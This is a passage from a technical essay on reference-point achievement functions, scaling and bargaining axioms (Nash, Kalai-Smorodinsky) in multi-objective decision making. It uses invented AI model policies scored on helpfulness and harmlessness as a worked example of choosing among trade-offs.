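A continuous function cannot have exact signs and also guarantee Pareto optimality. Suppose a continuous function were order-representing and also gave a higher value to any outcome that dominates another. If the reference point is (60, 58), a hypothetical outcome of (60, 70) meets both levels, so its value is at least zero. But (59.9, 70), (59.99, 70) and so on miss the helpfulness level, so their values are below zero. These outcomes get arbitrarily close to (60, 70), so continuity requires the value there to be exactly zero. The same reasoning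 gives zero at (60, 58). The two outcomes therefore tie even though (60, 70) dominates (60, 58), which contradicts the assumption.

Wierzbicki had stated this incompatibility in 1980. De Castro proved it in *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions*, a 2025 paper that aims to formalize the theory. He wrote that the literature had quoted the basic properties of achievement functions without formally proving them. This is slightly overstated, because Wierzbicki's 1980 paper contains a short proof of the reachability result. De Castro's treatment is more general. He describes each function by the corner-shaped region where its value has the favourable sign, and shows that full Pareto optimality requires a corner wider than a right angle. Under mild conditions, any function with such a region is also order-approximating.

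The approximate sign seems better for choosing a policy. A developer can easily check whether the selected assistant misses a level by half a point, but may not notice that an assistant is dominated without a full list to compare it with.

### How much the levels control

Raising both reference levels by the same amount lowers every surplus of every assistant by that amount, so it changes all the values equally and leaves the ranking alone. For the six assistants, the selection therefore depends only on the difference between the two levels:

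| Helpfulness level minus harmlessness level | Selected assistant |
|---|---|
| below about −60 | E |
| about −60 to −12 | D |
| about −12 to 12 | C |
| about 12 to 60 | B |
| above about 60 | A |

A developer who asks for (60, 60) and one who asks for (90, 90) both get C. Only the reported value differs, at 2.04 for (60, 60) and −28.56 for (90, 90).

Barbati and Greco (2026) explain in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* that the reference point affects the ranking only through the minimum, since its contribution to the sum is the same for every option. A family of reference points therefore produces the same ranking.

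This gives some support to the critics who saw reference points as weights under another name. With two objectives on fixed scales, one number determines the selection, just as one weight does in a weighted sum. But a 24-point range of that number selects C, which no weight can do, and the levels can also be used to report how far the wish was from being met. In some versions of the function, the levels also set the scales, and the equivalence between reference points no longer holds.

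The same result limits what anyone can infer about a decision maker's aspirations from their choices. Barbati and Greco infer the weights and the reference point from a decision maker's ranking of a few options. They tested this on a problem of choosing among ten items within a budget, scored on three objectives, using a formula to simulate the decision maker. Several very different sets of weights reproduced the ranking of four options exactly. The weight on the first objective was 0.24 in one set and 0.75 in another.

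They used an extra rule to choose one balanced set, then used that set to search for a new option. The first attempt found the option the formula rated highest. This is encouraging, but it is one small example with a perfectly consistent decision maker. They describe the inferred reference point as one representative of a family, not as the person's true aspirations.

### Aspiration and reservation levels together

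A decision maker who can name both an aspiration level aᵢ and a reservation level bᵢ for each objective gives the method more to work with. Wierzbicki first converts each score into a partial achievement σᵢ, which is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the objective's range, then

- σᵢ = β(fᵢ − bᵢ) / (bᵢ − lᵢ) for scores below the reservation level,
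- σᵢ = (fᵢ − bᵢ) / (aᵢ − bᵢ) for scores between the two levels,
- σᵢ = 1 + α(fᵢ − aᵢ) / (uᵢ − aᵢ) for scores above the aspiration level.

The analyst picks positive numbers α and β that make the slope steepest below the reservation level and flattest above the aspiration level. The overall value for k objectives is

s = (minᵢ σᵢ + ε Σᵢ σᵢ) / (1 + kε).

Dividing by 1 + kε ensures that an option exactly at all its aspiration levels gets 1. Suppose the developer aspires to 70 on both objectives and sets both reservation levels at 45, with ranges from 20 to 95, α = 0.4, β = 2 and ε = 0.01:

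| Assistant | Helpfulness σ | Harmlessness σ | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | −2.00 | −1.97 |
| B | 1.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| E | −2.00 | 1.40 | −1.97 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The method selects C, whose value puts it about two thirds of the way from what the developer would tolerate to what they want. If the developer raises the harmlessness levels to 60 and 85, C's value falls to 0.09 and the method selects D, at 0.21. B's value falls below zero because B misses the new reservation level. B still remains a candidate, whereas the threshold method excludes any option that misses a floor. If no option met the reservation levels, the method would still return one, and its negative value would show that none met them.

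The partial achievements resemble degrees of membership in fuzzy logic, which run from 0 for "not at all satisfied" to 1 for "fully satisfied". Wierzbicki was willing to show users such degrees on a screen but did not use them in the optimisation. Capping the values at 1 would make all options above the aspiration levels tie, so the software would be satisficing again.

When the decision maker wants an objective neither to exceed a target nor to fall short of it, Wierzbicki uses two pairs of levels, one pair on each side of the target. A level can be a path over time instead of a single number. In a model of a country's forests, for example, a planner might state the wood prices and forest quality wanted in each of the next fifty years. Wierzbicki cites psychological findings that people cannot weigh more than seven to nine separate outcomes together, but argues that they can judge a whole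 curve at a glance.

### Computing the selection

The developer can calculate the value for each of six assistants and pick the highest. Searching a large space of possible decisions is harder, because the minimum has a kink wherever two surpluses are equal. The best option usually lies on such a kink, as C does for the reference point (70, 70).

For linear models there is an exact way round this. The solver gets an extra variable z and the problem

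maximise z + ε Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ), subject to fᵢ(x) − rᵢ ≥ z for every i.

Because a larger z is better, the solver raises z until it equals the smallest surplus. The formula no longer contains a minimum, so if the objectives and constraints are linear, the problem is an ordinary linear programme.

The version with two levels also fits this form. When the slopes get flatter as the score rises, each σᵢ is the lowest of three straight lines, so the solver needs only one more variable and three inequalities for each objective. The same conversion works when some decisions must be whole numbers. *Interactive Specification and Analysis of Aspiration-Based Preferences* describes a tool that turns levels the user sets on a screen into these partial functions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis used the tool to study water quality and land use.

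In nonlinear models, algorithms for smooth functions are more reliable. Wierzbicki therefore offers a smooth approximation for use with aspiration levels alone:

s = 1 − ((1/k) Σᵢ (1 − σᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p), with σᵢ = (fᵢ − aᵢ) / (uᵢ − aᵢ).

Because 1 − σᵢ equals (uᵢ − fᵢ) / (uᵢ − aᵢ), the formula measures a distance from the upper ends of the ranges, weighted by the aspiration levels. Wierzbicki is right that it is not a distance from the reference point. It is a form of compromise programming and, like other forms, can miss options that lie in a dent in the front. If C had scored 61 on both objectives and the developer aspired to (70, 70), the formula would rank B and D above C at p = 2, but C above both at p = 4. Wierzbicki recommends values of p from 4 to 8, because larger values approximate the corner better but make the problem numerically harder to solve.

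### Other functions, other selections

The same reference point can lead to different selections under different achievement functions. Wierzbicki's 1979 paper used a penalty instead of a minimum. For objectives to be maximised, his function adds up the squares of the surpluses and subtracts ρ − 1 times the squares of the shortfalls, where ρ is greater than 1. Its results for the reference point (60, 58) depend heavily on ρ:

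| ρ | Selected assistant | Shortfall from (60, 58) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | 10 on helpfulness |
| 5 | B | 8 on harmlessness |
| 10 | C | none |

C meets both levels, yet the function selects it only when ρ is above about 6.9. Wierzbicki considered such settings secondary and would leave them to an optimisation specialist, because the decision maker can always move the reference point and get a different option. That reasoning holds when the decision maker works interactively, but a developer who sets the levels once and releases the resulting policy would be relying on the specialist's choice of ρ without knowing it.

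Using the minimum also has a drawback. Luque, Ruiz and colleagues point out in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches* that functions built on the largest deviation don't let a small deviation on one objective compensate for a large one on another. For the reference point (80, 70), B meets the helpfulness level and is 20 points short on harmlessness, while C is 18 and 8 points short. The prototype selects C because its worst shortfall is smaller (18 against 20), although its total shortfall is larger (26 against 20).

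Someone who cares about the total can use an additive achievement function, which adds up the shortfalls and would select B. *A new achievement scalarizing function based on parameterization in multiobjective optimization* (Nikulin, Miettinen and Makela, 2012) connects the two approaches with a whole-number setting that ranges from counting only the largest shortfall to counting them all. Other researchers use one set of weights for reachable reference points and another for unreachable ones.

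All these functions take the reference point as given. De Castro also proposed a "bivariate" achievement function, in which the optimiser chooses the reference point too, from a set fixed in advance. He intended it for a group whose members want different things, or for one person unsure what to aim for. His worked example has three candidate reference points and two objectives to minimise. The best available outcomes miss the three points by about 0.35, 1.21 and 2.00, and the method returns the first point and its outcome. He describes the chosen point as an aspiration that the group can rationally hold.

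Applied to the assistants, the method would favour low reference points. If three colleagues proposed (70, 70), (60, 58) and (85, 40), it would choose (60, 58) and C, because their value of 2.06 is the highest in the table. A fourth colleague could have their point chosen instead by proposing (10, 10), which gives C a value of 53.04.

De Castro's reachability theorem assumes that every reference point in the set is at least as good as some Pareto-optimal outcome. This assumption excludes (60, 58) and (10, 10). Among the remaining points, the method still favours the easiest to approach, but a group may have good reasons to prefer a more demanding one.

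## Scales, weights and ranges: what else decides the choice

Colleagues who agree on a reference point can still end up with different assistants, because the method also has to compare a shortfall on one objective with a shortfall on another. The prototype function compares them directly. This works for the six assistants because both of their scores run from 0 to 100. But if the developer recorded harmlessness from 0 to 1, the reference point (85, 40) would become (85, 0.40). B would still be 5 points short on helpfulness, while A would be only 0.2 short on harmlessness, so the method would select A instead of B, which it selected in the original units.

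To fix this, the software normalises each surplus, dividing it by a number that puts the objectives on a common scale. Several numbers are reasonable, and the one used can determine which assistant the developer releases.

### Two scalings, two assistants

A common divisor is the objective's range, the distance from the nadir to the ideal, which is 75 for both objectives here. Another is the distance from the ideal down to the reference level. For (85, 40), that distance is 10 for helpfulness and 55 for harmlessness. With ε = 0.01, the two scalings give these values:

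| Assistant | Divided by the range | Divided by the distance from ideal to reference level |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.268 | **−0.357** |
| B | **−0.066** | −0.503 |
| C | −0.307 | −2.319 |
| D | −0.466 | −3.528 |
| E | −0.868 | −6.555 |
| F | −0.334 | −2.522 |

Dividing by the range selects B, and dividing by the distance to the ideal selects A. In the right-hand column, one point of helpfulness counts as much as 5.5 points of harmlessness (55 / 10), so B's 5-point shortfall on helpfulness counts for more than A's 20-point shortfall on harmlessness. The developer stated the same levels both times, so the choice of divisor alone determines whether the method selects B or A, which is 30 points less harmless.

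When the decision maker states only aspiration levels, Wierzbicki suggests dividing by the distance from each level to the ideal, or to some upper bound beyond it. This makes sense if people ask for nearly the best possible value when an objective matters a lot to them. A developer who wants 85 for helpfulness and only 40 for harmlessness, each out of a possible 95, probably cares most about helpfulness. But if 85 is just the score of a competitor's assistant, it isn't evidence of how much helpfulness matters, and the range is a better divisor. The weights also become extreme when an aspiration level is close to the ideal. With a helpfulness level of 94 the divisor is 1, so one point of helpfulness counts as much as 55 points of harmlessness. A level of 95 would mean dividing by zero, which is why Wierzbicki requires every aspiration level to lie below the upper bound.

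He also offers a version that treats shortfalls and surpluses differently. Apart from a constant, it divides a shortfall by the distance from the reference level to the lower end of the range. B misses 5 of a possible 65 points, while A misses all of a possible 20, so this version selects B. A high aspiration level makes each missing point count for less in this version, but for more when the divisor is the distance to the ideal.

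*A classification of the weighting schemes in reference point procedures* (2009) sorts nine schemes by what their weights mean. Some weights only normalise the objectives, while others express a preference that comes from either the decision maker or the design of the method. Preferences that come from the design need more attention because the decision maker may not know they are there.

### Aspiration levels as Chebyshev weights

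Dividing by the distance to the ideal turns each aspiration level into a weight. Steuer and Choo (1983), in *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming*, used a weighted Chebyshev distance ("Tchebycheff" is another spelling of the same name). Write uᵢ for the upper end of objective i, at or slightly above the ideal. The distance to minimise is then

maxᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ − fᵢ(x)).

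Now set each weight to wᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the aspiration level. As in Wierzbicki's smooth approximation, each weighted shortfall is then 1 minus the scaled surplus:

wᵢ(uᵢ − fᵢ(x)) = 1 − (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) / (uᵢ − rᵢ).

The objective with the largest weighted shortfall from the top therefore has the smallest scaled surplus over the aspiration level, so minimising the distance selects the same option as maximising the smallest scaled surplus. Adding the small sum to both formulas, with the same weights, doesn't change this.

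Only the ratio between the weights matters. For (85, 40) the weights are 1/10 and 1/55, or about 0.85 and 0.15 once they add up to 1. The conversion also runs backwards, from weights to levels:

rᵢ = uᵢ − t / wᵢ, for any positive t.

Because t is free, reference points on the same line through the ideal point share the same weights. For example, (90, 67.5) is on the same line as (85, 40), so it also selects A. Lowering both levels of (85, 40) by 20 gives (65, 20), which selects B. When the divisors were fixed, lowering both levels equally could not change the selection.

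In Steuer and Choo's procedure, as Kaliszewski describes it, the software picks several sets of weights, finds the best option for each and shows these options to the decision maker, who picks a favourite. The software then repeats the process with a narrower range of weights around those that produced the favourite. Measured from the ideal point, weights on helpfulness of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 select E, D, C, B and A respectively from the six assistants. If the developer prefers C, the next round might try 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which all select C, so the search can stop.

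Every version of the function contains weights, and the versions differ in who sets them. Dividing by the range gives each objective a weight, here 1/75. If the divisor is instead the distance to the ideal, a developer who types in (85, 40) sets a weight ratio of 5.5 to 1, perhaps without realising it. An early working paper by Wierzbicki presented reference points as something to use "instead of weighting coefficients", which is accurate about what the decision maker has to state but not about the calculation.

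Kaliszewski describes the difference geometrically. A weight method starts every search from one point just above the ideal and changes the direction, so successive searches fan out. A basic reference-point method keeps the direction and moves the starting point, so the searches follow parallel lines. Stating both aspiration and reservation levels changes the starting point and the direction together. If the aspiration levels stay fixed just above the ideal and only the reservation levels move, the method becomes a weight method. He saw that one program could therefore offer both kinds of method, which would let researchers compare them fairly. *A Combined Tchebycheff/Aspiration Criterion Vector Interactive Multiobjective Programming Procedure* combines the two, using Steuer and Choo's sampling in the early rounds to find promising regions.

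Any Chebyshev weight on helpfulness from about 0.42 to 0.58 selects C, which no weighted sum can select. For linear problems, though, *Relating reference points and weights in multiple objective linear programming* shows that solving the reference-point problem also yields the weights with which a weighted sum would reach the same option. These weights are the dual variables, which measure how much each constraint limits the result. A decision maker can inspect them afterwards, as Wierzbicki proposed.

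### Weights that depend on whether the point is attainable

Raising a weight can also have opposite effects on either side of the reference point. Suppose the developer cares more about helpfulness and triples its weight, leaving harmlessness at 1. With equal weights, the method selects C for the unattainable point (70, 70). After the change, C's 8-point shortfall on helpfulness counts as 24, which is more than B's 20-point shortfall on harmlessness, so the method selects B, the more helpful policy, as the developer intended.

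For the attainable point (45, 20), tripling the weight on helpfulness backfires. B exceeds the levels by 35 and 30 points and C exceeds them by 17 and 42, so with equal weights the method selects B, whose minimum surplus is 30 against C's 17. With the tripled weight, C's helpfulness surplus counts as 51 and its minimum rises to 42. B's minimum stays at 30, so the method selects C, which is 18 points less helpful. A larger weight inflates the helpfulness surplus, which makes the other objective more likely to set the minimum and so decide the choice.

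In *A two‐slope achievement scalarizing function for interactive multiobjective optimization*, Ruiz, Miettinen and colleagues (2012) propose a function with one set of weights for attainable reference points and another for unattainable ones. The function applies the right set without first testing whether the point is attainable. The researchers also give a psychological reason for using two sets, which is that decision makers react differently in the two cases.

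The test is unnecessary if one set of weights applies to shortfalls and the other to surpluses. When a point is unattainable, every option has a shortfall, so the shortfall weights determine each option's smallest value. When it is attainable, any option that meets all the levels ranks above any that doesn't, and the surplus weights determine which of the options that meet them is selected. If the developer multiplies helpfulness shortfalls by 3 and helpfulness surpluses by 1/3, the method selects B for both (70, 70) and (45, 20).

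Ruiz and colleagues expect their function to bring a dialogue to a satisfactory option sooner, but their tests examined only its computational efficiency on example problems. The function also requires the decision maker or analyst to set twice as many weights.

### Estimating the range

Dividing each objective by its range requires both the ideal point and the nadir. The ideal point is easy to compute by maximising each objective separately, but the nadir depends on the whole Pareto front, which is usually unknown. The traditional shortcut is to estimate the nadir from a payoff table, in which each row lists the scores of the option that maximises one objective. The lowest entry in each column is the estimate for that objective.

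For the six assistants, the rows are A (95, 20) and E (20, 95), so the estimate is (20, 20), which is correct. With two objectives, the estimate is always correct if the rows are Pareto optimal. Along the front, more helpfulness always comes with less harmlessness, so the most helpful assistant is also the least harmless. A tie can produce a row that isn't Pareto optimal. The seventh assistant, at (95, 15), is as helpful as A, and if the software returned it instead of A, the harmlessness estimate would be 15.

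With three objectives, the option that is worst on one may not be best on any other. Consider four more invented assistants, scored on speed as well:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| R | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 10 |

All four are Pareto optimal. S is slow but combines helpfulness and harmlessness better than the others. Since S isn't the best on any single objective, it isn't in the payoff table, and the table gives a worst speed of 40 instead of the true 10. The estimated range of speed is therefore 50 instead of 80. For the reference point (70, 65, 40), the method selects S if it uses the true ranges, which scale S's 30-point shortfall on speed to 0.375. With the estimated range, the scaled shortfall is 0.6 and the method selects P.

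Isermann and Steuer (1987), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, measured how often this happens. They generated random linear problems, ten of each kind, computed the true worst values and compared them with the payoff tables. One set of experiments varied the number of objectives:

| Objectives | Ranges estimated wrongly | Average share of a range missed | Average of the largest share missed in each problem |
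|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 35% |
| 7 | 83% | 12% | 33% |

Ten problems per row are too few to compare five objectives with seven, but the jump from three to five is hard to dismiss. Using only Pareto-optimal rows did not fix the tables. In a worked example with four objectives, 6 of the 25 Pareto-optimal corner solutions scored below the original table's minimum on at least one objective. When Isermann and Steuer rebuilt the table from Pareto-optimal rows, the number rose to 12. The original table had also set the minimum for one objective too low, at −25.5 instead of 3.5.

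Better estimates take more work. Isermann and Steuer proposed an exact procedure for linear problems that moves from corner to corner of the Pareto-optimal set. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000), in *Nadir Values*, gave a general method for three objectives and described the problem as very difficult for more than two. Wierzbicki instead widened the payoff table's range "somewhat arbitrarily". That may be enough for drawing a scale on a screen, but widening the range also changes the weights.

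### An unchosen assistant can change the choice

Even an exactly known range depends on which options are on the list. A decision maker with no levels in mind might ask for a neutral choice. Wierzbicki defines this by placing the reference point at the midpoint of each range and dividing by the range. For the original six assistants, the midpoint is (57.5, 57.5). The method selects C because it exceeds the midpoint by 4.5 points on each objective, and no other assistant exceeds it by as much on both.

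Now add assistant H, which scores 100 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. H is Pareto optimal, because nothing else is as helpful. The ideal moves to (100, 95), the nadir to (20, 0) and the midpoint to (60, 47.5), with ranges of 80 and 95:

| Assistant | Neutral value without H | Neutral value with H |
|---|---|---|
| B | −0.098 | **0.029** |
| C | **0.061** | 0.027 |
| H | – | −0.500 |

The selection changes from C to B, although neither assistant has changed and nobody would release H. H's harmlessness score of 0 lowered the midpoint by 10 points, and B now meets it. B leads only slightly, but C was well ahead before. Someone could therefore get B released by training a useless assistant and adding it to the list. Some bargaining theories have an axiom that rules out this kind of dependence.

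Stating a reference point doesn't always prevent the problem. With the reference point (85, 40) and division by the distance to the ideal, the method selected A. Adding H raises the best helpfulness from 95 to 100, so the helpfulness divisor grows from 10 to 15. B's 5-point shortfall now counts as 0.33 instead of 0.5, while A's shortfall still counts as 0.36. The method therefore selects B, even though the developer's levels haven't changed.

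### Normalising while the search is still running

Ranges are harder still to estimate when the software has to find the options and a reference point guides where it looks. Tanabe (2023), in *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, tested this with three evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations. He ran each algorithm without normalisation and with three ways of estimating the ranges:

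- from the current population alone,
- from the best values found so far and the worst values in the current population,
- from the best values found so far and an archive of the worst values among undominated solutions.

Tanabe's tests used 15 mathematical problems with known true fronts. Each combination had 31 runs, and the reference points were near the middle of the front. In four of the problems, each objective's scale was ten times that of the previous one.

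The range estimates were mostly much worse than those of a conventional algorithm that explores the whole front. As a population converged on the region near the reference point, it lost the solutions at the ends of the front, and an estimate based on the current population drifted away from the true ideal point. The archive instead kept poor solutions from early in the search, because the algorithm seldom returned to the ends of the front to find better ones.

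Normalisation still mattered when the objectives had different scales. R-NSGA-II did worst without it on these problems at every stage of the search, but usually did best without it when the scales were similar. MOEA/D-NUMS, the only one of the three algorithms built on an achievement function, did best on differently scaled problems with the archive-based range estimate, but did worse with either of the other two estimates than with no normalisation. For r-NSGA-II, the archive-based estimate was worse than no normalisation with two objectives and usually the best option with four or six. Tanabe found that no method was best overall, though the archive-based one did relatively well. He also found that better range estimates did not reliably lead to better final solutions, so a developer cannot choose a normalisation method by the accuracy of its ranges alone.

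These problems are artificial, and each run could evaluate up to 50,000 solutions. A developer who has to train an assistant for every evaluation would see far less of the front. Guiding the search with a reference point reduces the number of training runs, but some of the skipped runs would have helped show the objectives' ranges.

### Fixing the scales and testing the result

A developer can avoid much of this by fixing the scales before scoring any candidates. The ends can come from the scoring system, here 0 and 100. The neutral reference point is then (50, 50), which selects C with or without H. Luque and colleagues mention another option: ask the decision maker for the worst value they would consider on each objective, and use those values in place of the nadir.

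Choosing a fixed scale also requires judgement. If every candidate scored between 90 and 95 for harmlessness, a scale from 0 to 100 would make those differences count for very little. Dividing by the observed range would make the same 5 points as important as the full range of helpfulness scores. Whoever sets the scale has to decide how much the 5 points matter, preferably before knowing which candidate benefits.

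The developer can then vary the levels and see whether the selection holds. *Equivalent reference points in multiobjective programming* (Luque, López‐Agudo and Marcenaro‐Gutiérrez, 2015) gives a way to do this without a full list of options. Its method uses the original reference point, the selected option and the weights to construct a set of other reference points that lead to the same option. For (85, 40), B and equal weights, the set contains every point whose helpfulness level is 30 to 45 above its harmlessness level. The full list shows that B is selected whenever this gap is between about 12 and about 60, so the set leaves out many reference points that also lead to B.

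Repeating the calculation with a different scaling is also useful. With range scaling, the developer can move either level in (85, 40) by up to 14 points in either direction and still get B. With division by the distance to the ideal, the method selects A, but it switches to B if the helpfulness level drops from 85 to 83. If the developer publishes both results and the scales, readers can see that the case for A depends on treating 85 as an unusually strong demand for helpfulness, and they can ask the decision maker whether it was.

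## Bargaining solutions and the axioms behind the choice

Different scales led to different assistants, and an achievement function gives no reason to prefer one scale to another. Bargaining theory starts with properties that a reasonable rule should have, called axioms, and works out which rules have all of them. The bargainers are usually people, but Rubinstein and Zhou (1999), in *Choice problems with a ‘reference’ point*, note that they can also stand for the considerations in one person's mind. We can therefore treat the choice among the six assistants as a negotiation between two colleagues, one who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about harmlessness.

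A bargaining problem has a set of available outcomes and a disagreement point d, which is what the parties get if the talks fail. Here d is the nadir, (20, 20). In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains over d. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a different rule, based on the fraction of their largest possible gain that each party gets. Here the largest possible gain is 75 for each colleague.

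| Assistant | Gains over (20, 20) | Product of gains | Smaller share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 and 30 | **1800** | 0.40 |
| C | 42 and 42 | 1764 | **0.56** |
| D | 30 and 60 | **1800** | 0.40 |
| E | 0 and 75 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 40 and 38 | 1520 | 0.51 |

Nash's rule ranks B and D equally, just ahead of C. Under this rule, a move is an improvement when one party's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Moving from C to B multiplies the helpfulness gain by 1.43 and divides the harmlessness gain by 1.40, so B ranks slightly above C. The result depends heavily on d. If both disagreement levels were above 26, the rule would select C.

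The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects C. With mᵢ for the ideal value of objective i, it maximises

minᵢ (fᵢ(x) − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ).

This is an achievement function that uses the disagreement point as its reference point, divides by the distance to the ideal, and leaves out the small added sum.

*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) gives the usual definition, which instead selects the outcome at which all parties get equal shares of their possible gains and no available outcome is better for everyone. This agrees with the max-min formula if every outcome worse than an available one is also available. In that case, some outcome gives everyone a share of at least t exactly when the point d + t(m − d) is available, so the largest t is reached where the straight line from d to the ideal leaves the set. A finite list may contain no outcome with equal shares. If C scored 63 for harmlessness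 instead of 62, the usual definition would select nothing, while the max-min formula would still select C.

The formula takes a plain minimum, so it can leave ties that the small sum would break. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to any number of parties by comparing the smallest shares first, then the next smallest, and so on, which breaks these ties correctly without ε.

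### Five axioms

We measure outcomes as gains over d. S is the available set, m(S) is its ideal point, and F(S) is the outcome the rule selects.

- **Pareto optimality:** no outcome in S dominates F(S).
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the parties leaves S unchanged, they gain equally, so F₁(S) = F₂(S).
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units changes the selected outcome only by the same conversion, so F(αS) = αF(S) for positive factors αᵢ.
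- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule did not select changes nothing. If T ⊆ S and F(S) is in T, then F(T) = F(S).
- **Monotonicity:** adding options without moving the ideal point harms nobody. If T ⊆ S and m(T) = m(S), then Fᵢ(S) ≥ Fᵢ(T) for every i.

Nash proved that on convex sets only the product rule satisfies the first four axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity and showed that, for two parties, only their rule satisfies the new list. To prove this, we rescale both possible gains to 1, so that the line from d to the ideal point leaves S at some point (t, t). Let T consist of (1, 0), (0, 1), (t, t), all mixtures of them and everything worse. T is symmetric, so a rule with these properties must select (t, t) from it. S contains T and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity both parties get at least t from S.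 No outcome in S dominates (t, t), so the rule selects it.

The table also includes the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest gain in the original units. This rule is the prototype achievement function without the small sum term. The entries apply to two parties and convex sets that include every worse outcome.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | only weak |
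| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Independence | yes | only if the ideal stays put | yes |
| Monotonicity | no | yes | yes |

Nash's rule can violate monotonicity. Suppose two parties can reach shares of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and any mixture of these. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75), which maximizes the product of the shares. Now add (1, 0.7) and its mixtures with the rest. The ideal point is still (1, 1), but Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.7), so the second party loses even though the options have expanded. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties about 0.77, slightly more than before.

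### The assistants do not form a convex set

If the developer could split users evenly between B and D, both rules would select that mixture. So their disagreement over the six assistants comes from the dent in the front, a case the classical theorems don't cover.

Some of the axioms then conflict. *The bargaining problem without convexity* shows that no rule selecting a single outcome can be both symmetric and Pareto optimal on every such set. For example, the list of assistants would be symmetric without C and F, so a symmetric rule would have to give the colleagues equal gains, but none of the four remaining assistants does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem still holds if we require only weak Pareto optimality and count worse outcomes as available. But from those four assistants, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would select a score of 50 on both objectives, which B and D each dominate.

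Xu and Yoshihara point out that Nash's symmetry axiom combined two ideas, anonymity and equity. Anonymity requires a rule that selects B to select D as well, and equity requires the selected outcome to give equal gains. Nash's solution selects both B and D, so here it satisfies anonymity but not equity. A developer who has to release one assistant would still need to break the tie, and a coin toss would favour one colleague.

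Monotonicity is also weaker on a finite list. The max-min formula selects B from A, B and E alone. Adding C leaves the ideal point unchanged but changes the selection to C, and the helpfulness colleague loses 18 points. Only the smaller share is guaranteed not to fall, and here it rises from 0.40 to 0.56. *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (Nagahisa and Tanaka, 2002) gives axioms that single out the rule even when the set is finite, using a modified monotonicity axiom and a weaker form of independence.

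### Is it a fault to violate independence?

Suppose the developer had never trained D and E. The best available harmlessness score would be 62, so the harmlessness colleague's largest possible gain would be 42 instead of 75. B would give that colleague 0.71 of the possible gain and the other colleague 0.80 of theirs. C's smaller share would still be 0.56, below B's 0.71, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select B. Removing D and E, which were not selected, changes the selection from C to B even though C is still available, which violates independence.

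A defender can say that the size of a concession depends on what the party could have had. If nothing more harmless than C is possible, then accepting B's score of 50 gives up less than it seemed to. This argument is reasonable when the range reflects real limits, but much less convincing when D and E are missing because nobody paid for the training runs. The developer would then release a less harmless assistant because they had searched less at the harmless end.

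People often violate independence too. *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) discusses two well-established effects. When subjects are split between two options, adding a third that only one of the two dominates pushes most subjects towards the dominating option. Adding an extreme option pushes them towards the option that is now in the middle. The paper explains both effects as bargaining between two "inner selves", each of which ranks the options by one criterion. Each self gives an option a score equal to the number of options it ranks below that one, and the person chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

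This rule needs no scales, and for the six assistants it selects C, which has three assistants below it on each objective. But it is easy to manipulate. Adding three inferior copies of B, scoring (79, 49), (78, 48) and (77, 47), raises the smaller of B's two counts from 1 to 4 while C's stays at 3, so B wins. The copies don't affect the max-min formula because they don't change the ideal point. People choose the way this rule does, but that doesn't make their behaviour a good model for software.

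A weaker axiom, which Xu and Yoshihara trace to Alvin Roth, requires independence only when the ideal point stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies it. Gerber's *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims* generalises this axiom by restating independence and monotonicity relative to a chosen summary of the problem. Bargaining theory also partly protects against the useless assistant H, which changed a neutral choice earlier, because the ideal point is based only on outcomes that give every party at least the disagreement level. H's harmlessness score of 0 excludes it if 20 is a real floor, but if 20 is just the lowest score on the list, adding H lowers the floor to 0.

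An achievement function with a fixed reference point and fixed divisors satisfies full independence because each assistant's value depends only on its own scores. Removing another assistant therefore cannot change that value. This is consistent with Nash's theorem, which covers rules that use only the available set and the disagreement point. A decision maker who states levels and scales supplies extra information. When the set of available assistants is partly accidental, as it is in training, that information seems a better basis for the choice than the observed range.

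### Bargaining from a reference outcome

Negotiators often start from an expired contract or an informal understanding. Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, added such a point to Nash's model. Their reference outcome r is better for everyone than disagreement but is not Pareto optimal, and all the parties agree that the solution should improve on it. The rule goes from r towards the ideal point and selects the last available outcome on that line. In max-min form it maximises

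minᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) / (mᵢ − rᵢ),

which is the earlier achievement function with each surplus divided by the distance to the ideal, again without the small sum.

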